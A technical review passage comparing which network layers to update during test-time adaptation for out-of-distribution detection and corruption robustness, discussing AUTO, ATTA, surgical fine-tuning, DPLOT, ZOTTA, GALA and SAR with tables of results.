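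Too many unknown inputs can harm performance by contaminating the stored examples. If the network gives a violin a 99.8% probability of being a bicycle, AUTO stores the violin as its example of a bicycle and then trains the block to keep classifying it as a bicycle. Yang and colleagues attribute occasional drops in performance at high shares of unknown inputs to this contamination, which may be why the texture result worsened at 90%.

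Fixed examples would avoid the problem, and replacing them during testing seems to bring little benefit. Fixed class prototypes built from training data gave an FPR95 of 13.21% and an ID accuracy of 78.27%, compared with 13.29% and 77.16% for updated examples, when half of the inputs were unknown and maximum softmax was the score. Yang and colleagues prefer updating the examples because it is more flexible when training data is scarce.

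AUTO's performance also depends on the mix of unknown inputs. Its FPR95 was 0.96% on house numbers alone and 46.27% on Places365 alone, but 42.16% when the stream contained both, well above the average of the two. Changing from one kind of unknown input to another had less effect. AUTO's FPR95 on Places365 was 51.75% after adapting to LSUN-Resize, about the same as the 52.35% when it started on Places365.

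### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

AUTO evaluates each image with the same network it updates. If it wrongly trains on an image of a bicycle, the network also becomes less confident on similar images, which are then more likely to fall below the margin. The falling margin counteracts this feedback, but there is no proof that it always falls fast enough.

Balachandran analysed the same kind of feedback in detectors that keep a bank of suspected unknown inputs and compare new images with it. Let $\rho$ be the share of the bank that really belongs to known classes, and suppose that the next input added is a mistake with probability $a + b\rho$. For $b$ below 1, the share of mistakes settles at

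$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

and for $b$ of 1 or more, mistakes take over the bank completely. The measured value of $b$ was about 0.95. At that value, a detector that starts with a 4.5% chance of a mistake ends up with a bank that is 90% wrong, because 0.045/0.05 = 0.9.

In tests on 96 combinations of networks and data, results were worst when at most 10% of inputs were unknown and the unknown inputs arrived in bursts. In those cases, more than 90% of the bank consisted of known inputs, and average AUROC was 16.3 percentage points lower than without adaptation. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 11.4 points.

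AUTO wasn't among the detectors tested. It could do better than them because it can let any number of images pass without an update, whereas they add a fixed fraction of every batch to the bank, even when the batch contains no unknown inputs. But mistakes could also hurt AUTO more, because one bad update to 13 million weights is harder to undo than a bad bank entry, which the system can delete.

Later work treats contamination as a central problem. *TTL* (2026) uses a model trained on both images and text to learn text prompts that describe unknown inputs. It identifies known images near the class boundaries as the source of contamination, and adds a loss that gradually separates them from the real unknown inputs it has collected. It also repeats its tests with three random orders of the images, while Yang and colleagues report a single figure for each setting.

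Balachandran breaks the feedback by using a frozen detector and frozen reference data to decide what to store. AUTO could similarly filter with the frozen network copy it already keeps for the consistency loss. But on CIFAR-100 that copy wrongly accepts more than 80% of unknown images at the usual threshold, and because it is frozen, its choice of pseudo-outliers would never improve. Balachandran's protected detector also ranks inputs by the original score, which prevents the collapse but leaves AUROC the same as without adaptation.

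## The subsets compared in out-of-distribution detection

Yang and colleagues tested seven versions of AUTO that differed in which parameters the gradient steps could change, and chose to update the last block. All seven used the same filter, stored examples and losses, so this test isolates the choice of parameters better than comparing AUTO with Tent would. They used the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over six sets of unknown images. The third column below converts FPR95 into a count.

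| Parameters updated | FPR95 | Accepted per 10,000 unknown images | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.53% | 8,353 | 74.34% | 77.51% |
| Block 1 | 77.72% | 7,772 | 78.77% | 78.27% |
| Block 2 | 79.59% | 7,959 | 77.44% | 77.47% |
| Block 3 | 35.18% | 3,518 | 90.23% | 75.38% |
| Block 4 | 11.85% | 1,185 | 97.36% | 77.90% |
| Normalisation layers | 20.21% | 2,021 | 95.19% | 77.32% |
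| Classifier head | 80.01% | 8,001 | 77.92% | 78.02% |
| Everything | 35.46% | 3,546 | 88.16% | 64.57% |

Suppose known and unknown images are equally common. The threshold accepts 95% of known images. Without updates, 47% of the accepted images are unknown, and this share falls to 11% when AUTO updates block 4.

The normalisation layers come second. Updating them lowers FPR95 by 63.32 points, about 88% of the 71.68-point reduction from updating block 4. If the update covers all the scales and shifts in the network, it changes 17,024 parameters, less than 0.1% of the total, while block 4 has 13.1 million. However, the model accepts 836 more of every 10,000 unknown images than it does when block 4 is updated.

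The number of parameters updated doesn't determine the result. The head has three times as many parameters as the normalisation layers, yet with the head updated, the network rejects only 352 more unknown images per 10,000 than the unadapted network. Updating all parameters does no better than updating block 3, and it leads to 1,294 more misclassified known images per 10,000 than the unadapted network produces.

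### Possible reasons for the order

Yang and colleagues didn't test why the parts rank in this order, so the explanations here are inferences.

Depth is probably one reason, because the early blocks of an image classifier respond mostly to edges, colours and simple textures, which a violin and a bicycle share. *ITP* (2024), a detection method that removes some of the head's weights for each test image, draws on an earlier finding that early layers produce similar features for known and unknown inputs, while later layers separate them better. That finding fits the sharp drop in FPR95 between block 2 and block 3. But the later blocks are also much larger, so the four block results can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

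According to *DCAC* (2026), unknown images that a network assigns to the same class look more like each other than like real members of that class. This may explain why learning from one unknown image helps with the next. If the network mistakes both violins and cellos for bicycles, the two instruments probably share features that bicycles lack. An update that lowers confidence when those features are present would then help with both.

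An idealised case shows how block 4 can use such a difference while the head stays frozen. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from neural collapse, a pattern in well-trained networks. The features of each class gather around their average, and the head's weights for that class point in the same direction as that average. Measured from the overall average, the directions of the $K$ classes are equally far apart, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two.

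Take weights of length 1 and an image whose features lie at distance $r$ along the bicycle direction. Its logit is $r$ for "bicycle" and $-r/(K-1)$ for every other class, so the top probability is

$$p = \frac{e^r}{e^r + (K-1)\,e^{-r/(K-1)}}$$

With 100 classes, this gives:

| Distance $r$ | Top probability | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 10.00 |
| 5 | 61.2% | 5.49 |
| 2 | 7.1% | 4.65 |
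| 0 | 1.0% | 4.61 |

Suppose the features of a bicycle image lie at distance 10 from the origin, and those of a violin image lie at distance 9 in the same direction. Any change to the weights of a linear head changes their logits in the ratio 10 to 9, so updating the head can't make the network's confidence low on the violin while keeping it high on the bicycle. Updating block 4 could move the violin's features to distance 2 and leave the bicycle's where they are, provided that the two images already differ in the output of block 3.

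The normalisation layers can also change features, which may be why they do so much better than the head. Inside a block, a ReLU follows the scale and shift. Suppose a channel has the value 3 for a bicycle and 1 for a violin. Ignoring the block's shortcut, lowering the channel's shift by 1 gives 2 and 0, so only the bicycle still activates the channel. The head has no ReLU after it, so changing one of its constants changes that class's score by the same amount for every image.

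The table does not show which normalisation layers matter. Block 4 contains 7,168 of the 17,024 scales and shifts, but no row gives results for updating these alone. The version that updates block 4 presumably changes them along with the convolutions. They could account for much of the benefit of updating block 4, in which case updating most of the 13.1 million parameters would be unnecessary.

One explanation for the poor result of full updating is forgetting, because AUTO's 100 stored examples may not be enough to hold 21 million parameters in place. The accuracy of full updating, 64.57%, is close to the 65.92% that Yang and colleagues got when they updated block 4 without any stored examples. A lack of flexibility can't be the cause, since full updating can reach any network that AUTO could reach by changing only block 4.

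Full updating also lowers accuracy by 12.94 points, far more than the separate updates combined. Updating only block 1, block 4 or the head raises accuracy slightly, updating only block 2 barely changes it, and updating only block 3 lowers it by 2.13 points. These five changes add up to a loss of about half a point. The updates may interfere with one another, because block 4 learns to handle features that the earlier blocks are changing at the same time.

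The size of the steps offers another explanation. To a first approximation, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on a subset $S$ changes the loss by

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_{i \in S} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Every parameter in the subset adds its squared gradient to the sum. If the squared gradients add up to 1 in block 4 and to 9 in the rest of the network, a full update changes the loss ten times as much as updating block 4 alone at the same rate. A full update may correct the prediction for a violin but disturb the predictions for many known images. Choi and colleagues found that full updating on corrupted CIFAR-100 images failed at a rate of 0.001, the rate AUTO uses, but worked at 0.0001, though their loss and network differed from AUTO's.

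### How reliable the ranking is

The step-size problem affects the whole comparison, because Yang and colleagues apparently used one learning rate for subsets that range from 17,024 to 21 million parameters. A rate that suits block 4 may be too high for the full network and too low for block 1 or the head. The ranking therefore applies to AUTO at one learning rate, and some of the weaker subsets might do better at another.

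The other settings may also favour block 4. When Yang and colleagues tested the filter's margins, AUTO's FPR95 on the texture photographs was 18.07%, the same as in the detailed results for the last block. They therefore seem to have tested the margins while updating block 4, and they give no corresponding results for the other subsets.

The subsets probably didn't learn from the same images either. AUTO filters images with the network it is updating, so updating block 4 leads it to select different later training images than updating the head does. This is a fair way to compare complete systems, but it makes it harder to tell how well each subset can learn from the same images.

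Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the comparison, but other results in the AUTO paper give a rough idea of the variation. For block 4 on Places365, FPR95 is 46.27% in one test and 47.54% in another with apparently the same settings. Accuracy varied by 0.74 points between runs that should have made the same predictions. The 8.36-point gap between block 4 and the normalisation layers is therefore probably real. The order of block 1, block 2 and the head is less certain, and their small gains in accuracy may be noise.

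The rows also don't all use the same detection score. The row without updates uses maximum softmax, but at least the block 4 row uses the energy score, since its figures are those that Yang and colleagues report elsewhere for AUTO with that score. The unadapted network has an FPR95 of 82.65% with the energy score, so updating block 4 improves FPR95 by 70.80 points, instead of 71.68, when both rows use it. If the row for the normalisation layers also uses the energy score, updating them still achieves 88% of that improvement.

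The mismatch matters more for the head, whose improvement shrinks from 3.52 points to 2.64 when the energy score is the baseline. When Yang and colleagues updated block 4 using only the stored examples, with no loss on outliers, FPR95 was 79.89%. Updating either block 2 or the head with all three losses gave almost the same result. Training on outliers therefore seems to have helped very little when either of those two was updated.

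The comparison gives only averages over six sets, which hide where the differences arise. Places365 alone contributes 65% of block 4's average FPR95. The normalisation layers could be slightly worse than block 4 on all six sets, or about as good on the easier ones and much worse on Places365 and textures. Which of these is true matters to anyone who expects unknown objects in ordinary photographs.

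These results come from one network trained on one data set. Yang and colleagues also compared the subsets on the same six test sets as in AUTO's main CIFAR results, so AUTO's reported performance benefits from choosing the subset that did best on them. This benefit is probably small when the best subset leads by eight points. But a new network might have a different best subset, and its user couldn't identify it without labelled unknown images.

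### What "BN" means in the comparison

The AUTO paper labels the row for the normalisation layers "BN", which could refer to the normalisation statistics, the affine parameters or both. The published pseudocode doesn't resolve this because it doesn't specify whether the normalisation layers run in training or evaluation mode.

The mode makes a large difference in PyTorch, the library that Yang and colleagues used. In evaluation mode, a batch-normalisation layer leaves its stored statistics unchanged. In training mode, it normalises with the current batch's statistics and, by default, moves the stored ones a tenth of the way towards them. After 20 such passes, the original values would make up only about 12% of the stored average, even if no gradient step had changed any parameters.

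The results suggest that the row refers to affine parameters. AUTO receives test images one at a time, and a batch-normalised network usually becomes much less accurate when it standardises features with the statistics of a single image, but here accuracy fell only from 77.51% to 77.32%. AUTO also trains by gradient descent, which can change scales and shifts but not statistics. The stored statistics may still have changed slightly during the updates, for example if the pseudo-outlier and the 100 stored examples went through the network as one batch.

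*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* warns that repeatedly updating affine parameters can lead to overfitting on later test tasks. AUTO's comparison of subsets averages results over separate sets of unknown images, so it can't show how well the normalisation layers would perform over a long series of different sets.

### A second comparison, in road scenes

The closest thing to a second test is in segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) aimed to detect pixels that belong to unknown objects in road scenes, even when those scenes look different from the training images.

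ATTA first compares a test image's normalisation statistics with the stored ones and converts the difference into a probability that the image comes from a new domain. It then averages the two sets of statistics, weighting the image's own by that probability. The second stage fits two overlapping bell curves to the pixels' detection scores, one for known classes and one for unknown, and uses them to estimate each pixel's probability of being unknown. ATTA then takes a gradient step that makes the network's predictions more confident for both the known classes and the unknown category, giving the unknown category extra weight because its pixels are usually rare. It restores the original parameters after each image.

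Gao and colleagues varied the parameters that this gradient step could change. These are the results on Road Anomaly, a set of road scenes with unusual objects, where the unadapted detector was PEBAL, a network with special training for detecting unknown objects:

| Parameters updated | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (PEBAL) | 44.58% | 87.63% |
| Everything | 31.99% | 92.20% |
| Feature layers | 32.00% | 92.19% |
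| Affine parameters | 34.30% | 91.73% |
| Final classification layers | 33.59% | 92.11% |

The choice of subset makes little difference here. Full updating works slightly better than the alternatives, although it did a lot of damage with AUTO. Updating only the final layers gives 87% of the improvement from full updating, whereas updating only the head was almost useless in AUTO's comparison.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. PEBAL was already a much better detector than the ResNet-34 with maximum softmax, so its features may separate known from unknown objects well enough for the final layers to use. Gao and colleagues also describe the head as several "final classification layers", which may be able to do more than the single linear layer of a ResNet-34. A road scene usually contains both known and unknown pixels, so the model can learn from both in even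 one step. Part of the improvement may not depend on the gradient step, because the first stage changes the normalisation statistics whichever parameters the second stage updates.

Resetting the model probably matters most for the full update. With one step per image, it has no time to forget much. Gao and colleagues tested what happens without resets, updating only the final layers:

| Updating on Road Anomaly | FPR95 | AUROC |
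|---|---|---|
| Reset after every image | 33.59% | 92.11% |
| Changes kept, first image order | 67.88% | 87.19% |
| Changes kept, second image order | 50.77% | 89.09% |

When the changes were kept from one image to the next, FPR95 was worse than that of the unadapted detector. The order of the images alone made a difference of 17 points, about twice the gap between block 4 and the normalisation layers in AUTO's comparison. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to the images having little in common, so that changes learned from one scene can cause errors on the next.

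AUTO also keeps its changes from one image to the next, and Yang and colleagues don't report how the subsets rank when the image order changes. AUTO's stored examples may make it less sensitive to order, but only repeated runs with different orders could confirm that. Resetting AUTO after every image isn't an obvious remedy, because it would erase what the network had learned from earlier unknown images.

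### No direct replication

No later work seems to have repeated AUTO's comparison on another network or data set. One reason may be that some newer detectors don't update weights, so they don't have to choose which parameters to update. *OODD* (2025) argues that updating parameters in batches can cause forgetting and unstable detection, and collects features of likely unknown inputs instead. *DCAC* also works without training.

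Research on open-set adaptation does update weights, but it usually compares complete methods. Lin and colleagues test their method against Tent and SHOT, among others, with equal numbers of known and unknown images. Tent and SHOT differ in both their losses and the parameters they update, so either difference could explain why one detects unknown images better. Li and Shelhamer compare networks with different kinds of normalisation layer, not different choices of which layers to update. They also point out that earlier evaluations of open-set adaptation measure detection inconsistently.

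*GeneralizeFormer* (2025) comes closer, because it compares subsets within one method. It generates new parameters for the normalisation layers and the classifier, and measures accuracy on images in unfamiliar styles. On PACS, generating only the classifier gave 84.0%, compared with 85.5% for the full method. The paper suggests that the normalisation layers matter more in ResNets. This 1.5-point gap is small compared with the one in AUTO, where the classifier was 68 points worse than block 4 in FPR95. A subset can therefore be nearly sufficient for accuracy under a change of style but almost useless for detecting unknown classes.

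A useful replication of AUTO's comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each subset, using unknown images that don't appear in the final test, and repeat every run with several image orders. It should also test updating only the scales and shifts in block 4, and updating only its convolutions. If updating only the scales and shifts came close to 11.85%, AUTO could get nearly all its benefit from updating just 7,168 parameters.

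## How the best layers depend on the kind of shift

In AUTO's comparison, updating block 4 of a ResNet-34 made it much better at rejecting unknown classes, while updating block 1 or block 2 hardly helped. Studies of accuracy under corruption, however, tend to find that updating early layers helps most, and some methods freeze the last block.

### Tests with labelled images

Labels make it easier to compare layers, because a bad result can't come from a loss that rewards wrong answers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned networks on small labelled sets of images from a new distribution. They updated one block at a time, froze the rest, and compared the results with updating everything. They tried three learning rates and chose between them on held-out images, so their ranking depends less on a single step size than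 AUTO's does.

"Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts" covers three kinds of shift. In the first, corruption changes the pixels. In the second, the classes stay the same but contain new subgroups. For example, a network trained on some kinds of vegetable has to recognise others. In the third, the relation between images and labels changes. CIFAR-Flip, for example, reverses the numbering of CIFAR-10's ten classes. In the training photographs of Waterbirds and CelebA, the labels are correlated with something irrelevant, as hair colour is with gender in CelebA, and this correlation is absent from the new data.

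| Change | Data set | Unadapted | Everything updated | Best single part | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| Corruption | ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First block |
| New subgroups | Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle block |
| New subgroups | Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle block |
| Labels | CIFAR-Flip | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
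| Labels | Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| Labels | CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

The pattern is consistent, but most of the gaps between the last two accuracy columns are small. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage of updating only the first block shrank as the number of labelled images grew, so the choice of layers matters most when there is little data.

Two further data sets show how large the effect can be in a vision transformer. Camelyon17 contains microscope images from hospitals with different lighting and processing. Updating only the embedding layer, the first in the network, gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for updating everything and 87.5% for updating the last three blocks. On satellite photographs from different regions and years, updating the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for everything and 36.0% for the embedding layer.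 Lee and colleagues say this is because the shift in Camelyon17 resembles a corruption, while the satellite images differ in the shapes and spacing of buildings. Anyone deploying a model would have to judge which kind of shift they faced before seeing any results.

In a more controlled test, Lee and colleagues damaged a ResNet-26 by adding noise to the weights of one part, then retrained one part on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

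| Part retrained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining the damaged part worked well every time. Retraining block 3, the last block of this network, also repaired a damaged head as well as retraining the head did (last column). But retraining the head brought a network with a damaged block 3 back to only 62.0%. AUTO's comparison also found large gains from updating the last block and almost none from updating the head.

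### The argument for a two-layer network

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, using the network

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$$

where the matrix $B$ is the first layer, the vector $v$ is the last layer, and $\phi$ is the ReLU function.

Suppose corruption turns every input $x$ into $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and leaves the correct output unchanged. Replacing the first layer's weight matrix $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the corruption exactly, because $BA^{-1}Ax = Bx$. Updating only the last layer may not be enough. For example, if the original network computes $\phi(x_1)$ and the corruption swaps $x_1$ with $x_2$, the frozen first layer passes on only $\phi(x_2)$, so later layers cannot recover $x_1$.

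Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by $t$. Multiplying $v$ by $t$ solves this, but changing the first layer may not. For example, if $v$ is 1 and $t$ is −1, the output would have to be negative, and a ReLU followed by a weight of 1 never gives a negative number.

These two results explain why the wrong layer can fail, but a full update can make either correction. To show how it can still do worse, Lee and colleagues prove that there are cases in which updating the first layer succeeds and updating both layers fails, when labelled data is scarce. Their proof uses networks without the ReLU. A small example of the same effect is

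$$f(x) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

In the training data, $x_2$ was always 0, and the network learned $v = 1$, $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$. In the new data the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, but there is only one labelled example, the input (0, 1) with output 1. Updating only the first layer raises $b_2$ to 1, which makes the network's output correct for every input.

If $v$ can change too, gradient descent in small steps raises both $v$ and $b_2$ until their product is 1, at $v \approx 1.27$ and $b_2 \approx 0.79$. The network now gets the new example right, but the change to the last layer has raised its output for the input (1, 0) from the correct value of 1 to 1.27.

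A real photograph gives many correlated inputs, and noise or pixelation destroys information that no matrix can restore. The argument therefore shows what can happen in a deep network, but not how often.

### The same comparison without labels

For unlabelled tests, Lee and colleagues used MEMO, a method that makes several altered copies of one image, averages the network's predictions for them and minimises the entropy of that average. They either reset the network after every image or kept the changes:

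| Parameters updated | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, kept | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| Early blocks | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The early blocks here are blocks 1 and 2 for CIFAR-10-C and block 1 for ImageNet-C.

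Updating the early layers gave the highest accuracy on both data sets when the network kept its changes, but updating all layers was best on both when Lee and colleagues reset the network after every image. Early layers therefore have an advantage under this loss because their changes accumulate well. When changes accumulated over thousands of images on ImageNet-C, updating all layers reduced accuracy to 1.8%. Updating the last layer had almost no effect in any of the four tests.

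Updating only the first layer was enough on CIFAR-10-C but didn't help on ImageNet-C, where the whole first block had to be updated. Other work also suggests that the earliest layers aren't always the best ones to update. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) measured how strongly each batch-normalisation layer of a ResNet-50 responds to a change of domain, and found that the middle layers responded most. Kim and colleagues, who add new layers to the network, found that with small batches the new layers worked best at early stages only. With larger batches, placing them at both early and middle stages worked better.

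### Selecting layers before deployment

If the shift is likely to be some form of corruption, a developer can test each block in advance. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Specific Block Selection and Paired-View Pseudo-Labeling for Online Test-Time Adaptation*, do this in a method called DPLOT:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class to get one prototype per class.
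2. Add Gaussian noise to the training images.
3. Update a single block by entropy minimisation on the noisy images.
4. Compute new prototypes, and measure their average cosine similarity to the old ones.
5. Restore the block, and repeat for all the others.
6. Rescale the similarities to run from 0 to 1, and select the blocks above 0.75.

A high similarity means that the block can adapt to noise without moving the classes in feature space. Early blocks had the highest similarity. At test time, DPLOT first updates only the selected blocks to minimise entropy. It then updates all parameters with a second loss, which makes predictions for an image and its mirror image agree with those of a slowly changing copy of the network.

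Yu and colleagues tested different thresholds on long streams in which the corruptions gradually became stronger and weaker again. These are the error rates, averaged over all severities:

| Blocks updated by entropy minimisation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation at all | 24.7% | 33.6% | 58.4% |
| One block | 9.2% | 24.8% | 37.8% |
| Blocks above 0.75 | 8.8% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
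| Blocks above 0.25 | 12.8% | 92.6% | 99.1% |
| All blocks except the lowest-scoring | 80.7% | 92.7% | 99.6% |
| Normalisation layers instead | 9.6% | 25.4% | 37.7% |

Updating nearly all the blocks by entropy minimisation destroyed the classifier on all three data sets. Updating selected blocks avoided this, as did updating the normalisation layers, and the selected blocks scored only 0.5 to 1.5 points higher.

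Selecting blocks made a larger difference without the second loss. In the same kind of stream, Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C was 74.8% when it updated its usual normalisation layers and 25.7% when it updated the selected blocks. Tent became more stable even though the selected blocks include convolutions as well as normalisation layers, which let it change the early part of the network more freely. SAR gained nothing from selection on CIFAR-10-C, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its reset mechanism.

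The collapse may also depend on the learning rate. DPLOT minimises entropy at a rate of 0.001, and full updating also failed at that rate for Choi and colleagues. DPLOT's second loss changes every parameter, but at a rate of 0.0001. The high errors in the table don't show whether full entropy updates would also fail at the lower rate.

ZOTTA (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects layers by how well their features separate ordinary images from corrupted ones. At each layer, it sorts the features of 64 ordinary and 64 corrupted images into two clusters and measures how well the clusters match the two kinds of image. The score, called purity, is 1 if the clusters separate the two kinds perfectly and about 0.5 if both clusters contain an even mixture. ZOTTA updates normalisation layers where purity exceeds 0.6, on the reasoning that a layer needs adapting only if corruption visibly changes its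 features.

In the vision transformer, purity was high in the early layers and fell to about 0.5 in the deep ones. Zhang and colleagues then updated three consecutive layers at a time. Updating layers 3 to 5 worked better than updating all the layers, while updating layers 6 to 8 worked worse. Both groups have the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from their position. Updating layer 0 also lowered performance, despite the early layers' high purity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this layer extracts basic features that should not change, and they allow early layers to be frozen separately. High purity therefore shows that corruption affects a layer but doesn't guarantee that updating it helps.

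ZOTTA estimates gradients from random changes to the parameters, and these estimates become less accurate as the number of parameters grows. ZOTTA therefore has an extra reason to update few layers, which doesn't apply to methods that use ordinary gradients. With ordinary gradients, EATA reached 66.5% on ImageNet-C when it updated all the transformer's normalisation layers and 59.4% when it updated only those in the last two blocks. The unadapted transformer scored 55.5%, so updating only the last two blocks' normalisation layers still gave about a third of the gain from updating all of them.

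Selecting layers in advance only works if the ranking carries over to new corruptions. *FORGE* (2026), which adapts small networks on microcontrollers without gradients, gives some evidence that it does. When it ranked 21 layers on one set of corruptions and again on another, five of the six most important layers were the same. On CIFAR-10-C, recalibrating the best eight layers raised accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 18.4 for all 21. However, both sets contained only image corruptions, so the results are little evidence for how well the ranking carries over to new subgroups or unknown classes.

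### Selecting a layer during use

*A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues, 2024; AAAI 2025) presents GALA, which chooses again at every step which layers to update. It selects layers whose updates keep pointing in the same direction, and works with any adaptation loss.

Write $u$ for the step that the loss proposes for a layer, and $D$ for the layer's total displacement, meaning how far its parameters have moved since a reference point. GALA computes the cosine of the angle between the proposed step and the displacement that would result from taking it:

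$$\cos\alpha = \frac{u \cdot (u + D)}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert u + D \rVert}$$

GALA then updates only the layer with the highest cosine, and makes no update if that cosine is 0.75 or lower. Every 20 steps, it moves the reference point to the current parameters so that old displacements can't block a necessary change of direction. It updates all layers at the first step of each window, when $D$ is zero and the cosine is 1 for every layer.

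Suppose a layer has moved a distance of 1. A further step of 0.1 in the same direction has a cosine of 1 with the resulting displacement, while a step of 0.1 at a right angle has a cosine of about 0.10, and GALA rejects it. But a step of 2 at a right angle has a cosine of 0.89, and GALA accepts it, because the step makes up most of the resulting displacement. Sahoo and colleagues describe this as a balance between direction and size. The rule therefore protects less against a sudden large update than against a small one.

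Their main tests used PACS, VLCS, TerraIncognita and Office-Home. One loss was SHOT's, and the other used pseudo-labels, which treat the network's own predicted class as the correct answer. These are the average accuracies:

| Network | Loss | None updated | All layers | Auto-RGN | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pseudo-labels | 64.78% | 60.77% | 64.00% | 66.47% |
| ResNet-18 | SHOT | 64.78% | 61.64% | 63.59% | 66.40% |
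| ResNet-50 | Pseudo-labels | 67.93% | 63.85% | 68.94% | 69.80% |
| ResNet-50 | SHOT | 67.93% | 63.03% | 66.31% | 69.17% |

Auto-RGN, from Lee and colleagues, gives higher learning rates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. It did at least as well as full updating on all seven of their data sets when it had labels. Without them, it did worse than no adaptation in three of the four rows here, perhaps because a large gradient can come from a confident mistake as easily as from a useful correction.

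GALA gained less than two points over the unadapted networks, and much of its advantage over updating all layers comes from avoiding the drop in performance that full updating can cause. On VLCS with pseudo-labels, the ResNet-18 scored 75.14% without adaptation, 65.69% with all layers updated and 75.48% with GALA.

Sahoo and colleagues also updated each of the ResNet-18's four blocks separately. The best block changed from one visual style or location to another, even within the same data set. In six of the 16 test domains, it also changed when they switched between pseudo-labels and SHOT's loss. A ranking of layers measured with one loss therefore may not hold for another.

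Sahoo and colleagues selected six domains where the choice of block mattered a lot. Average accuracy was 64.1% with the best block and 43.5% with the worst. Updating all blocks gave 53.6%, updating a random block at each step gave 53.1%, and GALA gave 59.4%. They used labelled test results to identify the best and worst blocks, which a deployed system couldn't do. Their selection of domains also makes the gap between the best and worst blocks larger than usual.

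The random baseline matters because a plausible diagnostic can fail to identify useful layers. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that a diagnostic had identified such layers. The diagnostic was used to choose three of a network's seven layer groups, and retraining them with labels fixed a net 22 errors. When the paper tested all 35 possible choices under one protocol, retraining the same three groups fixed nine. GALA did beat random selection by 6.3 points, but Sahoo and colleagues used a single random seed for that test.

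GALA's threshold seems to have little effect on accuracy. Average accuracy was the same to two decimal places at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, so the best layer probably exceeded both at almost every step. Updating one layer per step gave 68.57%, compared with 66.48% for updating every layer above the threshold. Restricting each step to one layer therefore seems to matter more than skipping unreliable steps.

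Sahoo and colleagues also tested GALA on a sequence of 15 corruptions without resets. Their table for this test has a caption that says accuracy, but its numbers are error rates. The column headings mark lower values as better, and the appendix gives the accuracy of GALA with SHOT's loss on CIFAR-10-C as 79.54%, which matches the 20.46% in the table. Read correctly, the results are:

| Loss | Layers updated | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
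|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 43.50% | 46.40% |
| Pseudo-labels | All | 88.72% | 98.63% |
| Pseudo-labels | GALA | 28.68% | 33.69% |
| SHOT | All | 89.33% | 97.32% |
| SHOT | GALA | 20.46% | 32.87% |

Updating all layers, again with a learning rate of 0.001, left both classifiers close to random guessing, which would give errors of 90% and 99%.

This table omits a baseline that makes GALA look less impressive. Yu and colleagues ran the same sequences on networks with the same designs and the same errors before adaptation. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics, without any gradient step, gave errors of 20.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 35.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-10-C, GALA with SHOT's loss was therefore no better than re-estimating the statistics alone, and GALA with pseudo-labels was clearly worse. GALA may have prevented the gradient steps from doing harm without getting much benefit from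 them.

### SAR's frozen layers and the limits of early updating

SAR, the more robust variant of Tent introduced in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), does the opposite of AUTO. It freezes block 4 of a group-normalised ResNet-50 and blocks 9 to 11 of a vision transformer, and updates only the scales and shifts in the earlier layers. The paper justifies this by citing earlier findings, including those of Choi and colleagues, that deep layers are more sensitive and more important to the original model.

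Updating only normalisation layers doesn't prevent collapse. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up to SAR, tested several methods on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, one after another without resetting the model. The images arrived one class at a time. All the methods below update only normalisation layers.

| Method | Normalisation layers updated | ResNet-50 (group) | Transformer (layer) |
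|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Tent | All | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| EATA | All | 23.1% | 15.7% |
| ROID | All | 39.6% | 56.8% |
| DeYO | Late ones frozen | 9.7% | 43.2% |
| SAR | Late ones frozen | 27.4% | 60.9% |

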